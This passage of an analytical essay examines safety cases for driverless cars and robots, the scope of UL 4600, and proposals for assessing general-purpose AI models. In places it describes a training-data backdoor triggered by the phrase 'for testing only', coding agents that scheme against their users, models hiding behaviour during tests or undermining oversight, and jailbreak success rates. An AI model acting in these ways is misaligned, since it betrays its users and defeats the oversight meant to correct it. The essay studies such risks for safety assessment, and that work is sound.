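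1. They took 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. This left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159.
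4. They kept the 64 that involved a Waymo car without a driver, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate.
5. They compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests this may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only two Waymo crashes.

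The judgement in step 3 is subjective, though counting every "maybe" as a crash probably made Waymo look worse. The human figures include areas Waymo didn't serve, such as Oakland. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. The exact size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but earlier studies that used other methods also found lower crash rates.

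The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, but human drivers would average only 1.1 over that distance. A fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a one-in-three chance of having none.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS concludes that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Teoh and colleagues write more cautiously that a lower crash rate than humans have does not by itself make a deployment "safe", partly because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

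### Totals and patterns

The IIHS study measures crashes, so it leaves out cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching anything. Waymo's crash rate would still have been 68% lower if its cars had blocked a fire engine every day. NHTSA's letter does not cast doubt on the study either, because cars can obstruct emergency crews often and still crash rarely.

A total can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a change that halves all road deaths but doubles the deaths of pedestrians. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

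| Deaths per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Someone who cares only about the total would welcome the change. Others would object that 20 more pedestrians die each year to make people in vehicles safer. But anyone who rejects the change for that reason has to defend 50 additional deaths a year. More data would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every number in the table.

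The IIHS study included too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show whether anything like this is happening with Waymo. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. They had one such crash with a pedestrian, and the interval for pedestrians also includes both much lower and higher rates than the human one.

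Of the 74 incidents that the San Francisco Fire Department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen note that the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency responders, so cars that behaved identically everywhere would still obstruct more crews there. The pattern therefore may not show that robotaxi companies impose more risk on a vulnerable community.

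Interpreting the 74 reports requires knowing how often robotaxis obstruct crews per thousand emergency calls, and how often human drivers do. Neither Koopman and Widen nor NHTSA gives such a rate. A city could collect this data, so obstruction is not inherently harder to count than crashes. A developer could use the rate as a safety performance indicator.

People who care only about total harm also need to look beyond crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues point out that any traffic that robotaxis add could reduce or even reverse their benefit to the population. Koopman and Widen add that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than human-driven cars.

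### Whether anyone can assess the constraints

The proposal's biggest weakness is that the list of constraints has no obvious end. The constraints come from stakeholders, and Koopman's February talk lists the car and insurance industries, regulators, legislators, road users and consumer advocates. An assessor has no clear way to tell when a set of constraints is "comprehensive". The stakeholders' demands may also conflict. For example, residents may want robotaxis to stay off a narrow street where passengers want to get out.

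Some possible constraints are also very hard to meet. Koopman suggests that the public judges each crash by whether people think they would have avoided it themselves, and asks whether manufacturers should treat this as an additional constraint. A developer would probably struggle to show before release that its cars will meet it.

A partial reply is that one constraint is often easier to check than one estimate of risk. An assessor can check on a test track whether a car leaves the lane for a fire engine. Estimating how many deaths result from delayed fire engines requires data that probably doesn't exist. Koopman and Widen also accept that designers cannot fully assess every such risk before release, since some requirements may come from court cases not yet decided.

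This reply works for individual constraints but not for the whole list. Somebody has to choose which demands count and resolve the conflicts between them, and Koopman and Widen do not say who. They describe their definitions as the start of a discussion. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) adopts their idea for any complex system, autonomous or not, which makes the choice of constraints even more open.

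Regulators could make some of these choices. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces that the agency has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles that are objective enough to satisfy federal law. The agency is also drafting safety guidance for developers. A rule about making way for fire engines could probably be written as an objective test, but a ban on unfair patterns of harm would be much harder to write that way.

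A more modest version of the proposal would combine a limit on total risk with the main duties that traffic law already places on human drivers, such as stopping at stop signs and making way for emergency vehicles. An assessor could check such a list. It would cover the rolling stop and the blocked fire engine but not the pedestrians in the table above, because no traffic law governs how a fleet distributes risk between the people inside its cars and the people outside.

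## Whether UL 4600 as written covers general-purpose AI models

UL 4600 does not cover a general-purpose AI model by itself, but it does cover a driverless vehicle that such a model steers. People can use a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, for many purposes its developer did not specify. Whether UL 4600 covers a household robot steered by the same model depends on how one reads a few words in the standard's scope.

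### The scope clauses

The third edition's scope, as UL gives it, contains three conditions:

1. The standard is for "vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode".
2. The vehicle drives and carries out its other normal operations without human supervision, and nobody expects a person to step in.
3. It gets from a clearly defined starting state to a clearly defined end state with no help from a person, although a person may choose the end state, as a passenger does by requesting a destination.

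The first edition's catalogue description suggests a much wider scope. Underwriters Laboratories called the 2020 text a "generalized autonomous system standard framework", with light road vehicles as a concrete example. Many of the prompts would suit other ground vehicles and "even other types of autonomous systems", although the standard did not specifically try to provide extensive prompts for them.

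The records of the second edition don't support the idea that the panel had narrowed the standard by 2023, although these two texts alone might suggest it. One catalogue page that carries UL's scope text gives the wide description for the 2022 edition, while UL's own entry for that edition has the clauses about vehicles. The cataloguer may have copied one of these descriptions from another edition. Both could also be accurate, since a general framework can have a scope clause about the products it currently addresses.

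UL's list of changes for the second edition does not mention the scope. In its notice for the third edition, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the publisher, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), writes that the standard "continues to cover autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision". The only change of scope in the notice is the addition of trucks.

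Elsewhere, UL says the standard covers "fully autonomous systems that move", and names mining, agriculture, maintenance and light drones as applications. It expects future standards to adapt UL 4600 to particular products. UL therefore seems to intend the standard only for systems that move.

Deborah Prince, who manages the standard, was interviewed for *UL 4600*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast episode from shortly before the third edition. According to the machine-made transcript, Prince said that the standard could be useful for robots as well as vehicles, and that the committee chose vehicles for the examples and pitfalls because it expected the biggest hazard there. Prince added that the committee now took the standard to cover anything meant for the road. These remarks are compatible if Prince meant that developers could borrow the method for robots outside the standard's scope.

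### Three arrangements

The table applies the conditions to a chat model that advises a person, a software agent that acts alone online, and a model that steers a machine. The third case has two columns because the answer depends on which machine the model steers.

| Condition | Chat model | Online agent | Model steering a delivery van | Model steering a household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
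| Is it a vehicle? | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Does it move? (UL's wider description) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it work without human supervision? | No, a person decides what to do | Yes | Yes, if nobody has to watch it | Yes, if nobody has to watch it |
| Does it have a well-defined start and end? | Seldom | For some tasks | Yes | For some tasks |

Suppose a chat model tells someone to clean a floor with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, and the toxic gas harms them. The model moved nothing, and a person judged the advice and acted on it. UL 4600's scope leaves out human driver performance, so it excludes even the case closest to driving, in which a chat model advises a person who is steering a car.

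A chat model can still be part of a safety case indirectly. For example, if a robotaxi company's mechanics follow a chat model's instructions for realigning sensors, and the safety case relies on their work, the model is one of the item's support processes.

General-purpose models can also fall under UL 4600 when they are used as engineering tools. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants to adopt a general-purpose coding agent. Its existing safety case covers human-written code, so its safety team has to look for new kinds of failure, including ordinary mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly works against its users. A robotaxi company adopting such an agent would have to address it under UL 4600, because the standard's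 scope includes defects in tools.

The online agent comes closer to meeting the conditions. An agent that manages a hospital's appointments may work all night without supervision, and a task such as moving Tuesday's appointments to Thursday has a clear start and end, although an instruction such as "keep the schedule running smoothly" does not. But the agent is not a vehicle and does not move, so it falls outside UL 4600 on any reading, even if it deletes an urgent appointment and a patient is harmed.

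The result changes if the agent plans routes for a robotaxi fleet. UL notes that an item includes functions outside the vehicle that help control it, such as a route planner in the cloud. The agent would then be part of the item, and the safety case would have to cover the possibility of the agent sending forty cars down a street that firefighters need.

A delivery van meets all the conditions, whatever kind of software steers it, so a developer may use a language model if the developer can argue that the van is acceptably safe. The model can run in a distant data centre. The scope excludes modes in which control lies outside the item, but UL's example of such a mode is a human driving remotely, and the note about cloud functions makes a remote model part of the item.

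The household humanoid is the hard case. It moves, but few people would call it a vehicle. Some of its tasks, such as carrying a box to a shelf, have a definite end, but others do not. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out that "clean the kitchen" includes unspoken expectations, including that the robot will not mix bleach and ammonia.

### Language models that control robots

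OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm the following week and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was good after five iterations.

A larger test followed in November, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, pouring water through a coffee dripper and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting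 and details.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and the next two succeeded in 43 and 41. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

General-purpose models now compete with software built specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots.

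These scores measure skill rather than safety. Most of the 39 failures would have harmed nobody, since a dish left on the table is not a loss as UL 4600 defines it. The successes don't prove safety either. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart correctly in all ten attempts, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

### What the safety case would need

Suppose a company builds a wheeled robot that delivers parcels on public streets without supervision and rents a general-purpose model from an AI company to steer it. The robot maker has to write the safety case. The model is one part of the item, along with the sensors, the motors, the phone link and the data centre.

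#### Training data

UL 4600's scope includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data. If the robot maker had trained the model itself, it could check whether the data contained enough examples of wheelchairs. Sinha and colleagues note that robot developers often lack full visibility into the data behind the models they adopt, so the maker often can't check this for a rented model.

Gaps in the data can be dangerous even when no part is broken. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, analyses a warehouse robot for Amazon Robotics. In one scenario, the robot fails to stop for people in yellow vests because its training data does not match them. In another, the warehouse lighting changes colour and the robot's perception accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months.

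The maker of the parcel robot could test for both problems without seeing the training data, but some weaknesses are almost impossible to find this way. Sinha and colleagues describe a possible attack in which someone plants text in the training data so that a harmless phrase, such as "for testing only", suppresses the model's safe behaviour. Ordinary tests would include that phrase only by luck.

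The maker could instead rely less on the model in its argument. Negri requires the warehouse robot to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance, at least 95% of the time. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot travels 20 cm in that time. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models respond slowly because of their reasoning and the internet connection. If the parcel robot moved at the same speed and waited three seconds for its model, it would travel 6 metres. Its maker would therefore want a conventional controller on board that stops for any obstacle, whatever the model commands.

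Such a controller makes the training data less important for avoiding collisions, but it can't prevent every kind of harm. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater or serves peanuts to someone with an allergy. A distance sensor would detect neither hazard, and they consider it infeasible to list all the rules a robot would need. The controller could therefore support much of the safety argument for a parcel robot, but far less for a household humanoid.

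#### Evidence from the supplier

UL 4600 lets a supplier provide its own part of the safety argument. A lidar supplier can state the sensor's range in rain and how often it fails. An AI company that sells one model for writing essays, developing software and controlling robots may not have specified any conditions for its use in parcel delivery. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests limiting the safety case for such a general system to specific applications, and the robot maker could specify the application.

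Even a cooperative supplier could not provide most of the evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found before the autumn 2026 tests that a model's ability depends heavily on how engineers connect it to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A result from one robot may therefore be a poor guide to another, so the maker has to test its own.

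To show with 95% confidence that the robot makes a certain dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries, the maker would need about 30,000 deliveries without that mistake. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the robotics company XDOF can run 480 trials a day on six two-armed robots. At that rate, 30,000 trials would take about 62 days.

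#### Model updates

If a robot maker finishes its tests before switching to a new model, that model might be out of date by then. XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after GPT-6 Astra. The average success rate on 16 tasks with real objects rose from 19.6% to 41.2% between the two versions, and the newer version unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground reports that nine of the ten best robot-control systems in its index came out within the previous three months.

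UL 4600's scope includes updates, so the maker would have to argue that the new version is acceptably safe too. A higher average score is not enough. Suppose an update raises the share of parcels delivered from 80% to 95%, while the share of encounters in which the robot gives way to a wheelchair falls from 99.9% to 99%. More parcels arrive, but the robot fails to give way ten times as often. (These figures are invented.)

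The maker's simplest protection is a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one. If the supplier can change or withdraw the model at short notice, the safety case has to cover that possibility, just as it has to cover the loss of the phone link.

A robot can also change without an update from the supplier. The models in Artificial Analysis' test wrote notes and code for themselves during practice. The firm started each scored episode from a fresh copy of these files, so nothing a model wrote in one episode affected the next. A parcel robot that kept adding to its notes on the street would gradually differ from the robot its maker had tested. The maker could freeze the notes before release or treat every change to them as an update.

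### A strict and a generous reading

On a strict reading of "vehicles", UL 4600 covers the delivery van and the parcel robot but not the humanoid. ULSE has recently called it "our standard for autonomous vehicles", and UL has separate standards for other machines. UL's *Automated Mobile Platforms (AMPs)* (2026) records a June 2026 revision of one of them, UL 3100. Another, UL 3300, covers service and entertainment robots. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025) reports that the US workplace safety regulator recognised the testing company UL LLC to certify products to UL 3300 from 31 December 2025. Negri's list of relevant standards for warehouse robots includes one for driverless industrial trucks but not UL 4600.

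The strict reading is right about the prompts, which make up most of the text. The panel added examples for heavy trucks in 2023, even though trucks share the road with cars. A humanoid robot differs from a car far more than a truck does. Its maker could work carefully through prompts about lanes, tyres and tunnels without being reminded of the hazard of a blanket on a heater, so an assessor's approval would mean less than it does for a van.

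On the generous reading, UL 4600 sets rules for the safety case of any autonomous machine that moves. This fits the word "products" in the title, the 2020 description and Prince's remark about robots. Fratrik and Nneji presented the standard to a mining safety partnership within months of its publication. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that developers may leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle and add others. The separate robot standards are only weak evidence against this reading, because UL intends that standards for particular products can refer to UL 4600 or require it.

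The generous reading is right that much of the standard has little to do with roads. A humanoid would have almost the same problems with training data, suppliers and updates as the parcel robot, and UL 4600 requires developers to address them all. But the generous reading relies on catalogue descriptions and remarks, while the strict reading relies on the scope clauses, which an assessor has to apply.

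Conformance is voluntary, so a company that makes humanoid robots can follow UL 4600's rules on either reading. On the generous reading, it can honestly tell its customers that the robot conforms to UL 4600, but on the strict reading it can say only that it used the standard's method.

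## Three views on extending the method to general-purpose models

UL 4600 covers only machines that move, so a company that sells a chatbot cannot conform to it but could borrow its method. The company would then have to decide what its safety case is about, and researchers have proposed three answers. Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to suggest doses of medicine. The safety case could be about the dosing assistant in this hospital, the model and everything it can do, or the software around the model that stops a dangerous dose from reaching a patient.

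Four features of UL 4600 are useful for comparing these proposals: it covers any source of harm, applies to the whole item, requires developers to justify what they leave out of the operational design domain (ODD), and uses feedback from the field. Few of the researchers compare their work with UL 4600, so the comparisons here are interpretations except where a source cites the standard.

### Assess the system in a defined use

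The idea of giving AI systems in general an ODD comes from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk without stating how people will use it. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to use one model in five applications needs five risk assessments.

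Khlaaf took the ODD from a report by the US road safety regulator and does not cite UL 4600. A car's ODD consists of things like road types and weather, which don't apply to a dosing assistant, so Khlaaf replaces them with five categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Doses for adults on one ward |
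| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds or supervises the system, or whose data it processes | Nurses, patients and the doctor who approves each dose |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise, from training data to user interface | A box that accepts body weight in kilograms or pounds |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability and similar attributes | Pregnancy |
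| Assets | Data, computers, money, staff and other things worth protecting | Patient records |

An assessor works through the categories, looks for hazards that arise when they interact, and rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf's worked example is a neural network that classifies skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups of people. When someone uses the network on non-white skin, it is therefore more likely to miss a cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood. It arises without any part of the system failing, and UL 4600 would treat it in much the same way, as an effect of biased training data.

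Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people, as Tesla's rolling stop showed for cars. Khlaaf therefore treats alignment as one requirement among others, not a substitute for a risk assessment.

The method takes a lot of work. Khlaaf's lists have 8 main kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for a single application. An assessor could dismiss most of them quickly, but would still have to repeat the work for each new application. The ratings are also partly guesswork, since Khlaaf considers it an open problem to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail.

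#### Upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli, of the University of York, develop the idea further in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use *downstream* safety to mean the assessment of a system in its context of use, and *upstream* safety to mean the assessment of a model's general abilities before anyone knows what it will be used for.

They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot must limit its force when it touches frail people, who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. An engineer who did not know where the robot would work could not tell which precaution mattered more.

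McDermid and colleagues are also sceptical about assessing components separately from their use, which UL 4600 allows for an "element out of context". One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, combine one on the rear axle with one on each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car would have been, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

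They still think upstream work is useful because it could show downstream engineers how a model tends to go wrong. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from their training data. Engineers who want to use a French driving system in Germany can turn this general weakness into specific questions about which road signs differ, whether the shared signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size and so readable by the car from the same distance.

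#### The BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, also from York, combine upstream and downstream work in one safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case balances safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy, integrates social and technical questions, and is grounded in established safety practice. It has four linked parts:

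- The *ethics argument* asks who benefits from the system and who bears the risk.
- The *system argument* deals with the hazards of the whole system in its setting, including the people who work with it.
- The *purpose-specific model argument* shows that a model trained for one task meets the safety requirements that follow from those hazards.
- The *general-purpose model argument* deals with dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them.

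One of their examples shows why the links matter. Researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in their dose can seriously harm the patient. Clinicians made large dose changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35% of the same cases. The researchers then added a penalty for large changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%.

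The first model learned a treatment strategy from its data, and the researchers had not specified that abrupt changes were dangerous, so the model had no fault in the everyday sense. The researchers needed knowledge of the ward to find the hazard and access to the training process to reduce it. The remaining 8% is more than twice the clinicians' rate, so anyone writing a safety case would have to explain why this is acceptable.

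The BIG argument has all four features of UL 4600. It starts from hazards rather than failures, and covers the whole system. It has one branch for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it, much as UL 4600 requires a developer to deal with unforecast snow. The makers of the dosing assistant, which is meant for adults, would have to say what happens when a nurse uses it for a child. Habli and colleagues also want developers to update the case as they learn how the system performs in use. They appear to cite an article by Koopman on UL 4600 as an example of safety-case work in the car industry, but they build on York's methods.

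The BIG argument is a template for an argument rather than a standard like UL 4600, so it has no mandatory clauses that an assessor could check. It also covers ethical questions, which UL 4600 leaves out of scope.

#### Dangers that do not depend on the intended use

The most serious objection to assessing systems in a defined use is that some dangers have little to do with that use. The hospital can restrict its assistant to one ward, but the company that made the model also sells it to the public. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will ignore a list of intended uses, and no honest company would write a safety case for that use. Even many good safety cases for legitimate uses could therefore fail to cover this danger.

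Habli and colleagues accept much of this. They worry about some abilities in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They want developers to ensure with high confidence that models do not behave in these ways, and then assess the safety risk once the context is known. They add that even the weapons example has a context, because the user also needs bad intentions and access to materials.

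This reply is reasonable, but it implies that somebody has to examine the model before its uses are known. The objection applies more strongly to Khlaaf's proposal than to the BIG argument, because Khlaaf's proposal requires a separate assessment for each application.

### Assess the model by what it can do

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly started from the model's abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The operational context is therefore very broad, with many people using the model in open-ended ways. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million per year.

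The sketch relies on an *inability argument*, which claims that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The developer builds it roughly as follows:

1. Identify how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Consult experts to set a *red line* for each route, an ability that the model must not have.
3. Test the model for these abilities, and ask outsiders to try to bring them out.
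4. Allow for improvements after release, such as a year of better prompts and tools. If the model improves by more than this allowance, prepare a new safety case.

The paper presents the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

In the capability approach, the danger often comes from a model that performs well. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous virus and the model answers correctly, nothing has malfunctioned. A model may become more dangerous as it gets better at biology, whereas a car becomes safer as it gets better at detecting pedestrians. Like UL 4600, the capability approach therefore doesn't require a malfunction for something to count as a hazard.

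McDermid and colleagues look for an equivalent of dangerous abilities in traditional safety engineering. They think such an ability most resembles what aircraft engineers call a *particular risk*, and is neither a hazard nor a failure mode. Engineers study these risks separately because a single event can defeat several protections. The classic example is an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. But McDermid and colleagues also argue that an ability is harmful only in some uses. A model that can obtain computers to run copies of itself might use them to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer.

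#### Thresholds in company policies and law

Companies turn this approach into rules by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. Nine of those policies include such thresholds.

Under OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process of creating a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model,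 and for a "Critical" model it also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind derives its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to do so.

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with its law on general-purpose AI, also uses capabilities. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers for each *systemic risk*, the code's term for certain large-scale risks. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, though they may also include what it tends to do and estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds.

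These policies change quickly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has chapters on risk reports and external review, and an appendix with notes on the levels. The policy is voluntary and concerns catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

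#### Ordinary harm and the hospital

This approach keeps UL 4600's view that harm need not involve a failure, but applies it to a much smaller set of harms. A model whose bad medical advice caused 900 separate deaths a year could still meet the objective in the sketch, because no single event killed 1,000 people. Under UL 4600, even a broken garden wall counts as a loss. The paper deliberately limits itself to catastrophic risks and notes that safety cases could address others. A few company policies are broader. Nvidia's, for example, includes large-scale unlawful discrimination.

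The approach also drops most of the argument about the item. The sketch describes the model's safeguards, who has access and how staff review suspected misuse, but not the hospital, its nurses or its other software. The duty to justify exclusions rarely applies, since open-ended use excludes almost nothing. The approach keeps a limited form of feedback, because monitoring continues and large improvements require a new case.

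#### The critique from safety science

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that frontier safety cases use the name of an established method but leave out much of its content. Habli also co-wrote both York papers discussed above.

Feakins and colleagues want frontier safety cases to begin earlier and continue until the developer retires the model. These cases now rely mainly on tests of a finished model. Aircraft, by comparison, are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights provide only part of the evidence. For weapons risks, the case could cover whether to filter dangerous material out of the training data, what later training and safeguards can do about the rest, and who accepts the risk that remains.

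Feakins and colleagues also find the definition of hazard inconsistent. They ask whether training a model towards a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. In ordinary safety engineering, a source of harm is a hazard regardless of the harm's severity, which the engineer assesses separately.

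Their own sketch fixes the first problem better than the second. It has controls for development, deployment and the period after deployment. But its top claim is still that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its two hazardous events are help with weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, so it too omits the dosing error.

Nobody seems to have published a reply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* anticipates part of one by mentioning that some industries start a safety case before development and update it throughout a system's life. It also suggests using safety cases to decide whether to begin training a model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses such steps.

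A defender of the definition of hazard could say that developers should deal with the worst outcomes first and leave doses to the hospital, which knows its patients. This resembles the argument for dividing car hazards between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and has the same weakness. It works only if the hospital does its part, and the hospital may need information about the model that only the developer has.

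#### When the model has the ability

A deeper objection is that the inability argument no longer holds once a model has the ability. Even before then, it is hard to prove that the ability is absent. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works internally.

They discuss three further arguments that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 for more capable models:

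- *Control*: safeguards prevent the model from causing unacceptable harm.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause harm, but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

McDermid and colleagues find deference the least convincing, because an adviser that learned from the same data as the model may make the same mistakes. They also point out that current safeguards fall far short of traditional targets. Safety engineers may require no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting have succeeded tens of percent of the time in some evaluations. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the model is used for, which the capability approach largely leaves unspecified.

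*Safety cases for frontier AI* admits that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. Its supporters can reply that this is a reason to measure abilities, because developers who don't will not know when their safeguards have become essential. This is a good argument for testing models, but it does not show that the safeguards work.

### Trust the model as little as possible

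Because it is hard to prove anything reassuring about a model, some engineers rely on other components. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes basing the safety argument on parts that people understand and depending on the AI as little as possible.

Testing alone cannot show that a critical aircraft system or a driverless car is safe enough. The aircraft system must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and a thousand copies would need more than a century to accumulate that many hours. Aircraft makers can manage with much less testing because they understand their designs. If they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, a given number of failure-free hours lets them predict roughly ten times as many more. Without that confidence, the best they can predict is a 50–50 chance of running the same number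 of hours again without failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot have this prior confidence in a trained model, because its behaviour comes from examples rather than from a design they can inspect. They therefore add a *guard*, a separate component that can overrule the model, as the parcel robot's conventional controller does. For example, an AI might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. The engineers then have to prove that these two systems work, but not that the AI flies well.

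The dosing assistant could have a similar guard, a simple pharmacy program that stores the maximum dose of each drug by age and weight and blocks anything higher. The hospital would not need to know why the model had suggested ten times the usual dose. But the program would not catch a permitted dose of the wrong drug, so the hospital would need another protection for that.

#### A guard has to know what is happening

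Guards are harder to build when they need to perceive complicated surroundings. The Uber prototype that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and it never determined her path. A guard that used the same perception system would have received the same changing labels.

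A guard can use simpler sensing, but this makes it crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite San Francisco's reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews, a hazard that emergency braking does not prevent.

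Another option is to add a second AI system with a different design and different training data. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 100 million. But if 1 in 100 of the situations that cause one system to fail also causes the other to fail, both fail once in a million demands. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible test that could establish independence. They accept diverse systems as useful protection but claim only modest confidence from them.

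#### Guards for language models

Developers usually build protections into the language model itself through further training. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome these guardrails but give them little weight in a safety argument, since they depend on the model and may fail along with it. They recommend separate, external checks.

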